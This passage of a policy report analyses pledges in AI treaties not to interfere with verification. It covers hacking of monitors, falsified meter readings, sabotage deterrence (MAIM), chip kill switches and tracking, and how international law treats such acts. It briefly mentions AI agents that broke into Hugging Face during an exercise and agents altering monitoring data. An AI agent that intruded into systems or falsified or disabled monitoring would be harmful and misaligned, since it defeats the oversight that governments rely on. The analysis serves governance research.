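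An intruder that can read files can often change or delete them too. B cannot know whether an intruder intends only to read them, and since Article XII of both drafts permits sabotage by hacking, B has good reason to assume that it intends sabotage. If B promised not to remove verifiers, it might therefore leave a saboteur in its systems.

B could also cite SALT II, the Cold War treaty that let each side encode its missile signals unless this impeded verification, and argue that locking a network is equally ordinary. But the drafts omit the 1972 exception for existing building practices, so A might call a new security measure "deliberate concealment". A would then have the same difficulty that Washington had with encryption, because it could not complain of being shut out without admitting that it had been inside B's network.

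### Three narrower rules

The simplest fix is to delete "cyber" from the pledge. Hacking would continue as it does now, at the hacker's own risk, and B could remove any intruder it found. A would lose little, because the verification body could still accept what A's hackers had learned. The IAEA already uses intelligence from its members. According to Scher and colleagues, it has benefited from satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment, and it required a special inspection in North Korea after states gave it intelligence about plutonium production.

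The deletion needs some care, because hacking can be used to monitor and also to interfere with monitoring. A pledge should stop protecting hackers who collect information, but it should not permit hackers to shut down a satellite's ground station.

A drafter could instead protect only passive collection, which picks up the heat, light or radio signals that leave a site anyway. This is close to what the 1972 promise covered in practice. Passive collection is harder to define on computer networks. A tap on a cable may change nothing, but someone has to reach the cable, which may be buried in B's territory. Measuring a distant server often means sending it a signal and timing the reply. The rule would have to require that the collector neither enter a system nor alter anything in it. Even then, it would mainly protect the search for large sites.

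A pledge that protected only agreed devices would cover monitoring inside declared buildings, where B's staff would have no reason to mistake a known meter for an attempted theft. It would not cover undeclared buildings, which contain no agreed devices. Satellites would also lose their protection, although they are the most likely way to find such buildings.

A pledge could protect both passive collection from outside and equipment that the host has let in. It would not protect break-ins. Intelligence services would still attempt them, and would be no worse off than they are today.

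### How much the reference to international law settles

Article X protects only monitoring that is "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". This might already exclude break-ins, but only if they are unlawful, and governments disagree about when entering a foreign computer violates sovereignty. The word "cyber" in Article II protects almost nothing if every covert entry is unlawful, but nearly all cyber spying if spying is generally lawful. Lawyers try to avoid readings that leave a treaty's words without effect, which favours protecting some hacking but does not settle how much.

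The United States and the Soviet Union could accept the same vague phrase in 1972 because neither was attacking the other's satellites. Network defenders remove intruders every day, so an AI treaty would face the question of whether hacking counts as verification almost immediately.

The answer would then depend on who decides disputes. Under both drafts, a party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't resolve the complaint, the council of fifteen can rule on it under the book's treaty. In the November draft, the council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself.

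The November draft also keeps the 1972 limit, covering only monitoring of compliance. But a hacker who enters a data centre to look for forbidden training may also see the model's design and copy it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns of the fine line between spying to follow a rival's progress and stealing secrets to overtake it. If state A hacks state B, B cannot check A's motives, and A may have both.

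### UNSCOM and the fear of spying

Iraq had an experience of this kind with the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the UN created after the 1991 Gulf War to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying for the United States. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military and security communications. Verification and espionage were hard to separate because some of the security services suspected of hiding weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so an intercepted call that helped inspectors find missile parts could also help someone locate him.

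The inspectors had already left in December 1998, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and UNSCOM never returned. Iraq had obstructed inspections for years, so the spying did not end them by itself. But it supported Iraq's accusation and damaged UNSCOM's standing with other governments. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, which had depended heavily on staff lent by governments, with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Inspections resumed only in November 2002.

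Scher and colleagues cite UNSCOM as a precedent for enforcement, because Iraq's failure to comply with inspections led to the bombing. The case is at least as relevant to their rules on information. Their technical body may not withhold anything from the United States or China, so a third country that opened its data centres would know that both governments were receiving the results for their own intelligence-based verification. This arrangement is at least open and mutual between the United States and China, but for India or France it would make official something close to what Iraq had complained about. The book's treaty offers more reassurance, because its agency does not share information about declared training runs unless it finds a violation.

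### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

The draft treaties permit sabotage only as a last resort. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies mainly on the threat of sabotage to restrain rival states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger them too. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait, and if every government knows this, none should dare to try for dominance.

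Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists between the leading AI powers. The possible responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They want rivals to make these steps clear in advance, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also expect the threat to give states leverage to demand inspections, which would reduce their dependence on espionage.

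Hendrycks and colleagues also draw on the ABM Treaty, but for its limits on missile defence, which kept each superpower vulnerable to the other. They want similar understandings that neither side will fortify its largest data centres against attack.

Much of the criticism concerns what each side can see. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that such a standoff would be stable only if each side had enough visibility and enough capability for sabotage. AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, published the argument that visibility will be poor because chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. American analysts could also make the opposite mistake. They might see China stockpiling chips for an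 ordinary cloud service, take it for a rush to build superintelligence, and set off an attack on a harmless project.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the plan is circular. A state is supposed to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it cannot tell when its rival has crossed the line that would justify the sabotage. It could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but the rival would have reason to resist this as blackmail. The line is also disputed. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear red line.

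Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined state. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the policy exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the work but never halted it, though MIRI concedes that the sample is small. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had warned earlier that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

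Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They do propose a red line, fully automated AI research, and cite projections that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They argue that other thresholds can start vague and become clearer through talks. As an example, they say the threat of retaliation seems to protect the American power grid from destructive cyberattacks, though nobody has published an exact threshold. However, the absence of such attacks is weak evidence that deterrence works, since rivals may have had other reasons to hold back.

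They also expect deterrence to begin with espionage and sabotage and develop into verification, because states will not build an inspection system without a strong reason. This partly answers the charge of circularity, since spying might reveal enough to support the first threats. But states would then be making threats before they had reliable information, so the early years would be the most dangerous.

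Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent:

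0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The figures are one analyst's judgement. Delaney notes that the steps also affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Even so, a chance of about one in four is high enough that a non-interference pledge must account for governments that keep sabotage as an option.

### Keeping the threat while promising not to interfere

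A government can promise to leave monitoring alone and still threaten to sabotage a forbidden AI project, just as it can threaten to bomb a weapons factory and promise not to shoot at the inspectors. Article XII of both drafts makes roughly this distinction. It allows action against AI development and the chips and facilities that directly enable it, and does not mention monitoring equipment. Except in emergencies, a state must first try measures such as sanctions. It must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the other parties may not retaliate if it follows the rules. A breach of Article X is not among the violations that justify sabotage, so one state could not attack another's data centre merely because the other had jammed a satellite.

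Similar agreements often leave these powers implicit. Scher and colleagues wrote them down because they regard the threat of using them as essential to compliance. Explicit rules also let them limit how the powers are used. The threat depends on agreed numerical limits and inspections, so it avoids some of the vagueness that MIRI criticised in MAIM.

Accurate monitoring also makes the threat of sabotage more useful. B has a reason to hold back only if A can see it doing so. If somebody falsifies the readings from B's meter, A may attack a harmless data centre, and B will conclude that restraint did not protect it. A government that relies on the threat therefore has a reason to protect the monitoring. A government planning a secret dash has the opposite interest, because it needs to go undetected for a few months.

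In practice, it is hard to sabotage a project without disrupting the monitoring too. A meter and the chips it measures share a building, and perhaps a power supply and a network, so an attack on the power could stop both. Covert sabotage is a bigger problem because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage deters a state even if it could never identify the saboteur. But a non-interference pledge works less well without attribution. If governments accept unexplained failures as a tool of policy, B cannot tell whether a dead network tap is an accident, a breach of the pledge or a side effect of permitted sabotage. The public statement under Article XII would help, but the attacker may delay it until "security permits".

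The two policies also conflict on security. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit supporters of MAIM, because rivals could then see more and would have less need for missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone. But a data centre that a rival state can easily enter may also be open to thieves, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for keeping model weights away from terrorists. A weak network would also make the monitoring easier to falsify.

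An agreed off-switch could ease this conflict. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in large groups of chips, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's. Hendrycks and colleagues also list joint off-switches among the measures that would make MAIM more stable. Neither government would then need hidden access, and engineers could secure the rest of the building as fully as they were able. But a third state might target the switch, and a government might use it as a weapon in an unrelated dispute, so a pledge would have to protect the switch as well as the meters.

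Mazarr would give up the threat altogether and have the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not overcome their distrust, so the proposal adds better intelligence, continued investment in AI and greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience to deter conflict. But a promise not to attack AI projects does not protect monitoring, since a state could spare its rival's data centres and still blind the rival's monitoring satellites.

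For resilience, Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which Article X would forbid if it impeded verification. A state could declare the hidden sites to inspectors and conceal them from everyone else. Under the November draft, this would not work between the United States and China, because the inspectors' findings go to the government that might attack.

A government that wanted to keep the threat of sabotage could write an exception for it into the pledge. It would promise never to deliberately disable or falsify agreed monitoring, even while attacking a forbidden project, and to announce immediately any attack that accidentally stopped a monitor. Open sabotage would remain possible, but a government that accidentally disabled a monitor during covert sabotage would have to admit the attack or break the pledge. Intelligence services may well refuse that condition.

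## What international law already forbids

A pledge would add little if hacking a rival's monitoring equipment were already plainly unlawful. No general treaty covers what states may do to each other's computers in peacetime, so whether such hacking is unlawful depends mostly on customary international law, the rules that form when states behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires it. In 2013 a UN group of government experts agreed that international law, including sovereignty and the law of state responsibility, covers states' use of computer networks, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026). The states that have since published their views disagree about what the law forbids. There are more than 100 of them, including those that published through a regional body, according to EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic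 service.

Whether interference is unlawful determines how the victim state may respond. Under the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024), a state may respond to an act that is unfriendly but lawful only with lawful measures, such as cutting economic ties. If the act is unlawful, the state may also take countermeasures, which are actions that would normally be unlawful. For example, it might withhold monitoring data that it owes the offender under a treaty. Countermeasures must be proportionate and reversible, and they must stop when the violation stops.

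### Whether sovereignty is a rule

A state can break international law simply by acting physically on another state's territory without permission. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The British navy returned a few weeks later to sweep the channel, partly to collect the mines as evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible for the explosions but also found that the minesweeping had violated Albanian sovereignty, and that Britain's need for evidence did not excuse it. A government that broke into a foreign network to look for forbidden AI training would face the same objection if the rule applies to computers in the same way.

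Britain maintains that sovereignty alone does not forbid cyber operations that fall short of unlawful intervention. Wright (2018), then attorney general, called sovereignty fundamental in the speech *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* but found no separate rule against such operations. Braverman (2022), a later attorney general, repeated the position in *International Law in Future Frontiers*, arguing that a prohibition must be clearly established and that the general concept of sovereignty is not clear enough to supply one. Braverman also wanted to protect legitimate computer traffic, which crosses borders millions of times a second.

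Governments may also doubt the sovereignty rule because, as *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017) observes, hesitant states seem to see more freedom to pursue their security aims without it. Hostile cyber operations seldom reach the thresholds of the other rules, so if Britain is right that sovereignty is not a rule in itself, most of them don't breach international law.

Few governments have followed Britain in denying that sovereignty is a rule that a state can breach. Schmitt's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020) lists France, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Austria and Switzerland as states that treat it as one. Britain entered a reservation when NATO's 2020 cyber doctrine did the same. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a legal survey that found 27 of the 32 allies on record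 by early 2026, with Belgium and Slovenia among the latest to publish. Most of the 27 treat sovereignty as a rule.

The United States' position is less clear. Terry (2024) notes in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* that the Obama administration considered violations of sovereignty unlawful, but that in 2020 the Pentagon's chief lawyer saw similarities between the American and British views. China declared in 2021 that sovereignty is legally binding in cyberspace, and listed unauthorised penetration of another state's networks as a possible violation. The two governments whose pledges would matter most for AI therefore interpret existing law differently.

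### How much harm a breach requires

States that accept the rule still disagree about what breaks it. The most influential answer comes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers that has no legal force. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, organised the study.

Under the manual, a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage in the target state, for example by overheating a server until it fails. The experts agreed that loss of function is also a violation when someone must repair or replace physical parts, but they could not agree about smaller losses. Canada, which endorses the manual's approach, says in CCDCOE's *Sovereignty*, a collection of national positions, that an operation is probably lawful if the victim only has to reboot or reinstall an operating system. Falsifying a reading disrupts the equipment even less,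 because it keeps working but shows the wrong number.

The manual's test for interference with governmental functions fits falsification better because it does not require damage. Its examples include changing data in ways that disrupt elections, tax collection or diplomacy. Canada's list of such functions includes national defence and the conduct of international relations, and checking a rival's compliance with a treaty arguably belongs to both. But Canada also requires significant harmful effects. One false reading might have none, while a month of false readings that hid a forbidden training run would have serious ones, though the victim could show this only after discovering the run.

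France's 2019 position sets a much lower threshold, covering any operation by another state that breaches the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system in France, according to Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019). Spying on a monitoring server, falsifying its data and shutting it down would all count. The African Union, which has 55 member states, took a similar view in January 2024. Its position, according to the text in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, is that any unauthorised access to infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, however little harm it causes. The union argues that a harm threshold would favour states with strong cyber forces, and cites the ICJ's warning in *Corfu Channel* that such exceptions end up serving the most powerful.

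Lawfare points out that France's operations against EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and Retadup, a network of infected computers, reached systems in many countries. By France's own standard, they violated those countries' sovereignty. Custom depends on what states do as well as what they say, so these operations weaken France's case. But Terry cites research that found no state accused of violating another's sovereignty had claimed a right to do so. Governments that deny or keep quiet about their hacking do little to establish that it is lawful.

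More recent statements accommodate both views. The EU declaration of November 2024 recognises that violating territorial integrity or interfering with governmental functions can breach sovereignty, but it sets no threshold, so France and Germany could both accept it. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) accepts that sovereignty prohibits cyber activity with significant harmful effects, but rejects the view that every intrusion is a breach. New Zealand would consider the scale of the effects, the aim of the operation and the nature of the target. If the target were a server that receives treaty data, that would probably count towards a breach.

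The choice of threshold also decides when a violation begins. *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace* reports, and criticises, the view of most of the Tallinn experts, who did not think it unlawful to install malicious code in a foreign system and keep it there. On their view, a government could hide code in a rival's monitoring server for years and violate sovereignty only when the code began to change the data. France and the African Union would consider the break-in itself a violation.

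### Why most lawyers think spying is lawful

The Tallinn experts agreed that customary law does not prohibit peacetime espionage as such, but the method can still be illegal. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) repeats their example of an agent who violates another country's sovereignty by entering it and planting malware with a USB stick. Canada says that cyber espionage does not breach territorial sovereignty, although the victim state may punish the spy under its national law. On Canada's view, a state may copy its rival's meter readings from abroad as long as the hacking does no harm.

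International law has long forbidden a state to exercise its power on foreign territory without permission. Terry argues that copying files from a server in another country breaks this rule, even if the hacker never leaves home. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023, American officials called it a violation of sovereignty without alleging any damage. An exception for cyber espionage would need broad support from states, and Terry finds too little of it. Brazil also holds that intercepting telecommunications violates sovereignty.

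The balloon is good evidence that a violation need not cause damage, but weaker evidence about hacking, because it was physically in American airspace. Terry also counts Russia and China as supporters of the strict rule, but infers this from their objections to a cybercrime treaty that lets police reach some computer data abroad. Terry acknowledges that both countries conduct massive cyber espionage. The African Union's statement is stronger support for the rule, though its ban on unauthorised access does not explicitly mention spying.

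States therefore tolerate espionage in practice, though a growing number have published legal positions under which much of it would be unlawful. Neither the practice nor these positions reliably protect chip keys or secret tests from theft. A pledge that counted such theft as interference would thus add a new prohibition, at least for states that share Canada's view.

### Whether a false reading coerces anyone

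The rule of non-intervention is less disputed, and even Britain accepts that it applies to cyber operations. Under the standard definition, from the ICJ's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion on a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its foreign policy. The court found that the United States had unlawfully intervened by arming and training the contra rebels.

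The first condition is easy to meet. The Czech position in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* lists joining and leaving treaties among a state's protected affairs. A government uses monitoring data to decide whether to stay in an agreement, which is a foreign policy choice.

Coercion is harder to establish. The EU declaration suggests that it could mean compelling a state to act, or not to act, against its will. A state that falsifies a reading deceives the other government without compelling it, because that government stays in the agreement willingly, believing that its rival is complying.

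Some governments define coercion more broadly. Costa Rica includes depriving a state of the capacity to make "free and informed choices", which fits falsified monitoring well. Braverman proposed that an operation can be coercive if it takes away a state's freedom of control, even when nobody can identify a specific act it forced on the victim. New Zealand requires an intention to deprive the victim of control, but would sometimes infer it from the effects. A state that falsified readings could reply that it only wanted to hide its own cheating, not to control anyone.

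Many governments, including those with narrower definitions, accept that hacking a vote count and changing the result can be unlawful intervention. The victim may not notice, so coercion evidently does not require an open threat. A false meter reading differs from a false vote count because it only influences officials, who still have to decide what to do, rather than determining the outcome itself. The two cases would be closer if the agreement made the readings decisive, for example by letting a state suspend its own limits only when the meter showed that its rival had exceeded them. Falsifying the reading would then take away an option the treaty gave the victim.

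Willmer (2023), in *Does Digitalization Reshape the Principle of Non-Intervention?*, finds that scholars who try to make the non-intervention rule more precise reach starkly different results. Wheatley (2023), in *Election hacking, the rule of sovereignty, and deductive reasoning*, explains that sovereignty has become central to the debate on election hacking because it avoids the need to show coercion. A state that complained about falsified monitoring would probably rely on sovereignty first for the same reason.

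### AI agents that no government sent

A private company's AI agent might also break into a monitoring system. Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Schmitt argues that autonomous software does not change this. If a military unit uses an autonomous tool, the act is attributed to its state, even if the unit did not foresee what the tool would do. But if a company runs an agent for its own purposes, as in the exercise in which agents broke into Hugging Face, the act is not attributed to the state where the company is based.

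That state may still have a duty of due diligence. In *Corfu Channel*, the court held Albania responsible for mines it was not proven to have laid, because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Applied to AI, this would require a government to act against a company's agent once the government knew that the agent was altering another state's monitoring data.

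Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)* calls it a customary obligation. The EU declaration requires a state to take reasonable measures once it knows, or ought to know, about the harmful activity, but not to watch every network. The African Union accepts a similar duty and adjusts it to each state's resources. New Zealand is not convinced that a binding duty exists, and would limit any such duty to what a state actually knows. ComplexDiscovery reports that Britain and the United States have concluded that the duty is not yet binding in cyberspace, so for them it remains a voluntary UN norm.

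The American position matters because many of the leading AI companies are in the United States. If only actual knowledge counts, a government can avoid the duty by not asking its companies what their agents are doing. Without a federal requirement that companies report incidents, the US government might first hear of a break-in from the victim. New Zealand expects a state to respond to a credible notification even without a legal duty. Two governments could turn that expectation into a promise that each will stop any private system on its territory that interferes with agreed monitoring as soon as the other reports it. An agent might do the damage within minutes, but the promise would at least limit how long the interference lasted.

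### Embassies, lawyers and inspectors

Diplomatic communications have much stronger protection. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 makes an embassy's archives and official correspondence inviolable, which rules out copying them as well as altering them. States often read embassies' files anyway, but the usual tolerance of espionage does not make this lawful. The EU declaration adds that even a state taking countermeasures must respect this protection. Vindobona's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* (2024) reports that Austria's 2024 position on cyber operations also deals with diplomatic law, whereas the African Union reserved its position on the subject. The convention would protect an AI warning that an embassy sent home, but not meter readings sent directly to a ministry.

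In *Timor-Leste v. Australia*, the ICJ ordered Australia on 3 March 2014, by fifteen votes to one, not to interfere in any way with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers about an arbitration between the two states, future talks on their sea boundary or related proceedings. Timor-Leste had brought the arbitration over an oil and gas treaty. It said Australia had bugged its government's offices during the treaty negotiations. In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of a lawyer preparing Timor-Leste's case and took papers and electronic data.

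The court based the order on the equality of states and their duty to settle disputes peacefully. It found it plausible that a state has a right to negotiate or go to arbitration without interference from the other side. The order was temporary, and the case ended without a final judgment in 2015, after Australia returned the papers. The court's reasoning would help a government whose rival hacked its lawyers during a dispute over a meter, but it is harder to extend to the meter's daily readings, since most of them will never become evidence in a dispute.

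International organisations have privileges too, but these protect them less well against hackers. In April 2018 four Russian military intelligence officers parked a hired car next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the organisation's Wi-Fi network. The OPCW was then working on the nerve-agent poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury and an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. On 13 April Dutch intelligence stopped the officers, who were travelling on diplomatic passports, and the Netherlands expelled them. Russia denied that they had been attacking the OPCW.

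The Netherlands had a strong claim that Russia had violated its sovereignty, because Russian officers were working on Dutch soil without permission. In 2020 the Czech Republic listed cyber operations by physically present foreign agents as violations of sovereignty, and expressly mentioned international organisations as targets. The Dutch claim would have been weaker if the officers had tried to enter the network from Moscow and only copied files. The Dutch did not need to settle the law before acting, since a state may expel foreign officials without proving that they broke international law.

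The OPCW has no territory, so it could not complain of a violation of its own sovereignty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member states to give it the privileges and immunities it needs on their territory and in places they control, and not to try to influence its staff in their work. Those provisions do not clearly cover a member that hacks the organisation remotely. A treaty that created a verification body for AI could close this gap by forbidding members to enter or alter the body's systems from any location.

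### How the rules apply to one set of false readings

Suppose state A hosts a power meter and state B receives its readings, the reverse of the arrangement in the report's first example. A breaks into the server in B where the readings arrive and changes the numbers. Everything keeps working, and B doesn't notice the change. In a second case, A changes the numbers in its own building before sending them. The table applies the existing rules to both cases, leaving aside anything A promised when it accepted the meter.

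| Rule | A changes the readings on B's server | A changes them in its own building |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty, as France and the African Union see it | Clear breach, because A broke in | Arguable, because any effects in B come from acts in A |
| Sovereignty, under the Tallinn tests | Arguable breach, as interference with defence or diplomacy | Arguable on the same ground, but weaker |
| Sovereignty, as Britain sees it | No separate rule to breach | No separate rule to breach |
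| Non-intervention | Arguable, if deception can be coercion | Arguable, if deception can be coercion |
| Law on espionage | No general ban on reading the data, and no permission to change them | Does not apply, because A reads its own meter |
| Due diligence | Adds little, because A itself is responsible | Adds little, because A itself is responsible |
| Diplomatic protection | Clear breach only if A alters embassy files or messages | No breach if A alters the numbers before they reach the embassy |

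Governments do not all accept that a general rule of international law clearly forbids either act. B's strongest claim concerns the break-in, but even there Britain would require proof of intervention. A monitoring agreement would normally oblige A to supply true readings, so changing them at the source would breach it. The agreement might not cover a server in B, a cable in a third country or a satellite, which is outside any state's territory.

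A binding pledge could forbid falsification in all these places, without requiring B to show damage, coercion or a violation of territory. B would still have to show that A was responsible, but it could then take countermeasures without first winning the argument about sovereignty. A purely political pledge would not create that right.

The two governments could also declare that existing law forbids falsified monitoring. Canada has encouraged states to agree that particular cyber operations are unlawful even if they disagree about the legal theory. China could sign such a declaration without changing its stated position, but the United States would have to give up some of the legal ambiguity that gives its own hackers more freedom.

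## How sovereignty applies to data centres, chips and model weights

How the law on sovereignty applies to an operation depends on whose territory the operation reached. This is easy to establish for a data centre, which stands in one country, draws power from the local grid and holds chips that an inspector can count. An AI model has no single location, since a company may train it in one country, run copies in five others and change them all from its head office. A pledge has to cover both equipment and software, because a monitor is a physical device but much of what could disable it is software.

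### Jurisdiction, inspection and the place of an act

Jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules and enforce them. It covers everything on the state's territory and, to a lesser extent, its citizens and companies abroad. Territory usually decides which state has jurisdiction over a building, but for data, control of the company that holds it can matter more. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from service providers under US jurisdiction wherever the providers store it. The United States could then get the emails through Microsoft, even though the server was still under Irish authority.

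Inspectors can count chips but not copies of a model, because finding one copy does not show how many others exist. A model with two trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about two terabytes at one byte per parameter. That fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in under half an hour.

Scher and Thiergart expect better methods of distributed training to let many data centres work as one, which is one reason they would track chips through the supply chain rather than search for secret sites. With such methods, a forbidden training run could be split across three countries, none of which has a site large enough to attract attention.

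It can also be unclear where an act of interference took place. Suppose someone in state A sends a command through a rented server in state D that stops a meter in state B. International law has long accepted that more than one state can claim jurisdiction over such an act. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey prosecute a French officer after a collision on the high seas, because the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship. By that reasoning, A could prosecute the attacker because the command began there, and B could because the meter stopped there. If A's government was responsible, B would also have the strongest complaint about sovereignty. D's complaint would be weak, since the server there only passed the command on.

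But if the meter was sending its readings to a fifth state, E, then E has lost information it relied on, although nothing happened on its territory. Sovereignty mainly protects the state where a device is located. A pledge could fill this gap by allowing complaints from every party that relies on the readings.

### The building

B has full authority over a data centre on its territory. It can license the building, inspect it or close it, even if a foreign company owns it. If another state sends agents inside to break the monitors, that state violates B's sovereignty on almost any view of the law. If B breaks the monitors itself, it probably breaches the monitoring agreement, but it doesn't violate another state's territory.

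A data centre can be subject to foreign law because of the chips it uses. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for certain shipments to data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or some other countries. An operator that already has the chips may also need a licence before it starts serving such a company.

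The United States cannot inspect a data centre in Malaysia, for example, without Malaysia's consent. But it can cut off the operator's supply of chips, so the operator has a strong reason to find out who its customers are and tell the US government. China never agreed to that kind of reporting, so a pledge that protected only agreed means of monitoring would not cover it.

### Chips, firmware and the H20 dispute

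Firmware is the built-in software that makes a chip work. Even when a data centre's operator owns the chips, their designer normally keeps the cryptographic keys that determine which firmware the chips will accept. The designer can therefore change how a chip in another country behaves by issuing an update, if the operator installs it. State B, where the chip is located, has authority over the chip, while the designer's home state, C, has authority over the people who hold the keys.

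China raised this problem with Nvidia in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers to fit within US export limits. On 31 July, about two weeks after the US government agreed to let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip and provide documents. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. It also claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature, but it published no technical evidence.

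Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches either, and that building one in would be a gift to hackers. These denials are hard for outsiders to check. Nvidia would have to prove that a function does not exist among tens of billions of transistors, and a later update could add a shutdown command to a chip that has none today. Beijing may also have had a commercial motive for raising doubts, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

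However, American lawmakers did propose location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require them in advanced chips before export. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the original text, which gave the department 180 days after enactment to do so, and adds that exporters would have to report violations such as disabled tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would also have the department study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

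By November the bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with two others aimed at China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include all three in the final package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century. If the location-check bill becomes law, future chips will contain part of what China suspected, although a location check is much less intrusive than a remote shutdown.

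Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's regional cloud, or a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Hoefer also warns that owners could route the location signals through proxies, and that the signals could expose sensitive sites. Proxies are less useful against a check that times the chip's replies, because a relay without the chip's private key can make the chip look farther away but not closer.

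Under a pledge, much would depend on whether the state being checked had agreed to the check. A Chinese owner who disables a tracker required by American law undermines American export controls, but China never accepted the tracker for verification. If both governments later adopted the tracker's signal for verification, secretly switching it off would breach the pledge. A company's consent to tracking in a sales contract does not count as its government's consent.

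It would be more serious if C's government ordered the designer to shut down chips in B remotely. B's complaint about sovereignty would be strongest if the chips then had to be replaced.

### Copies of model weights

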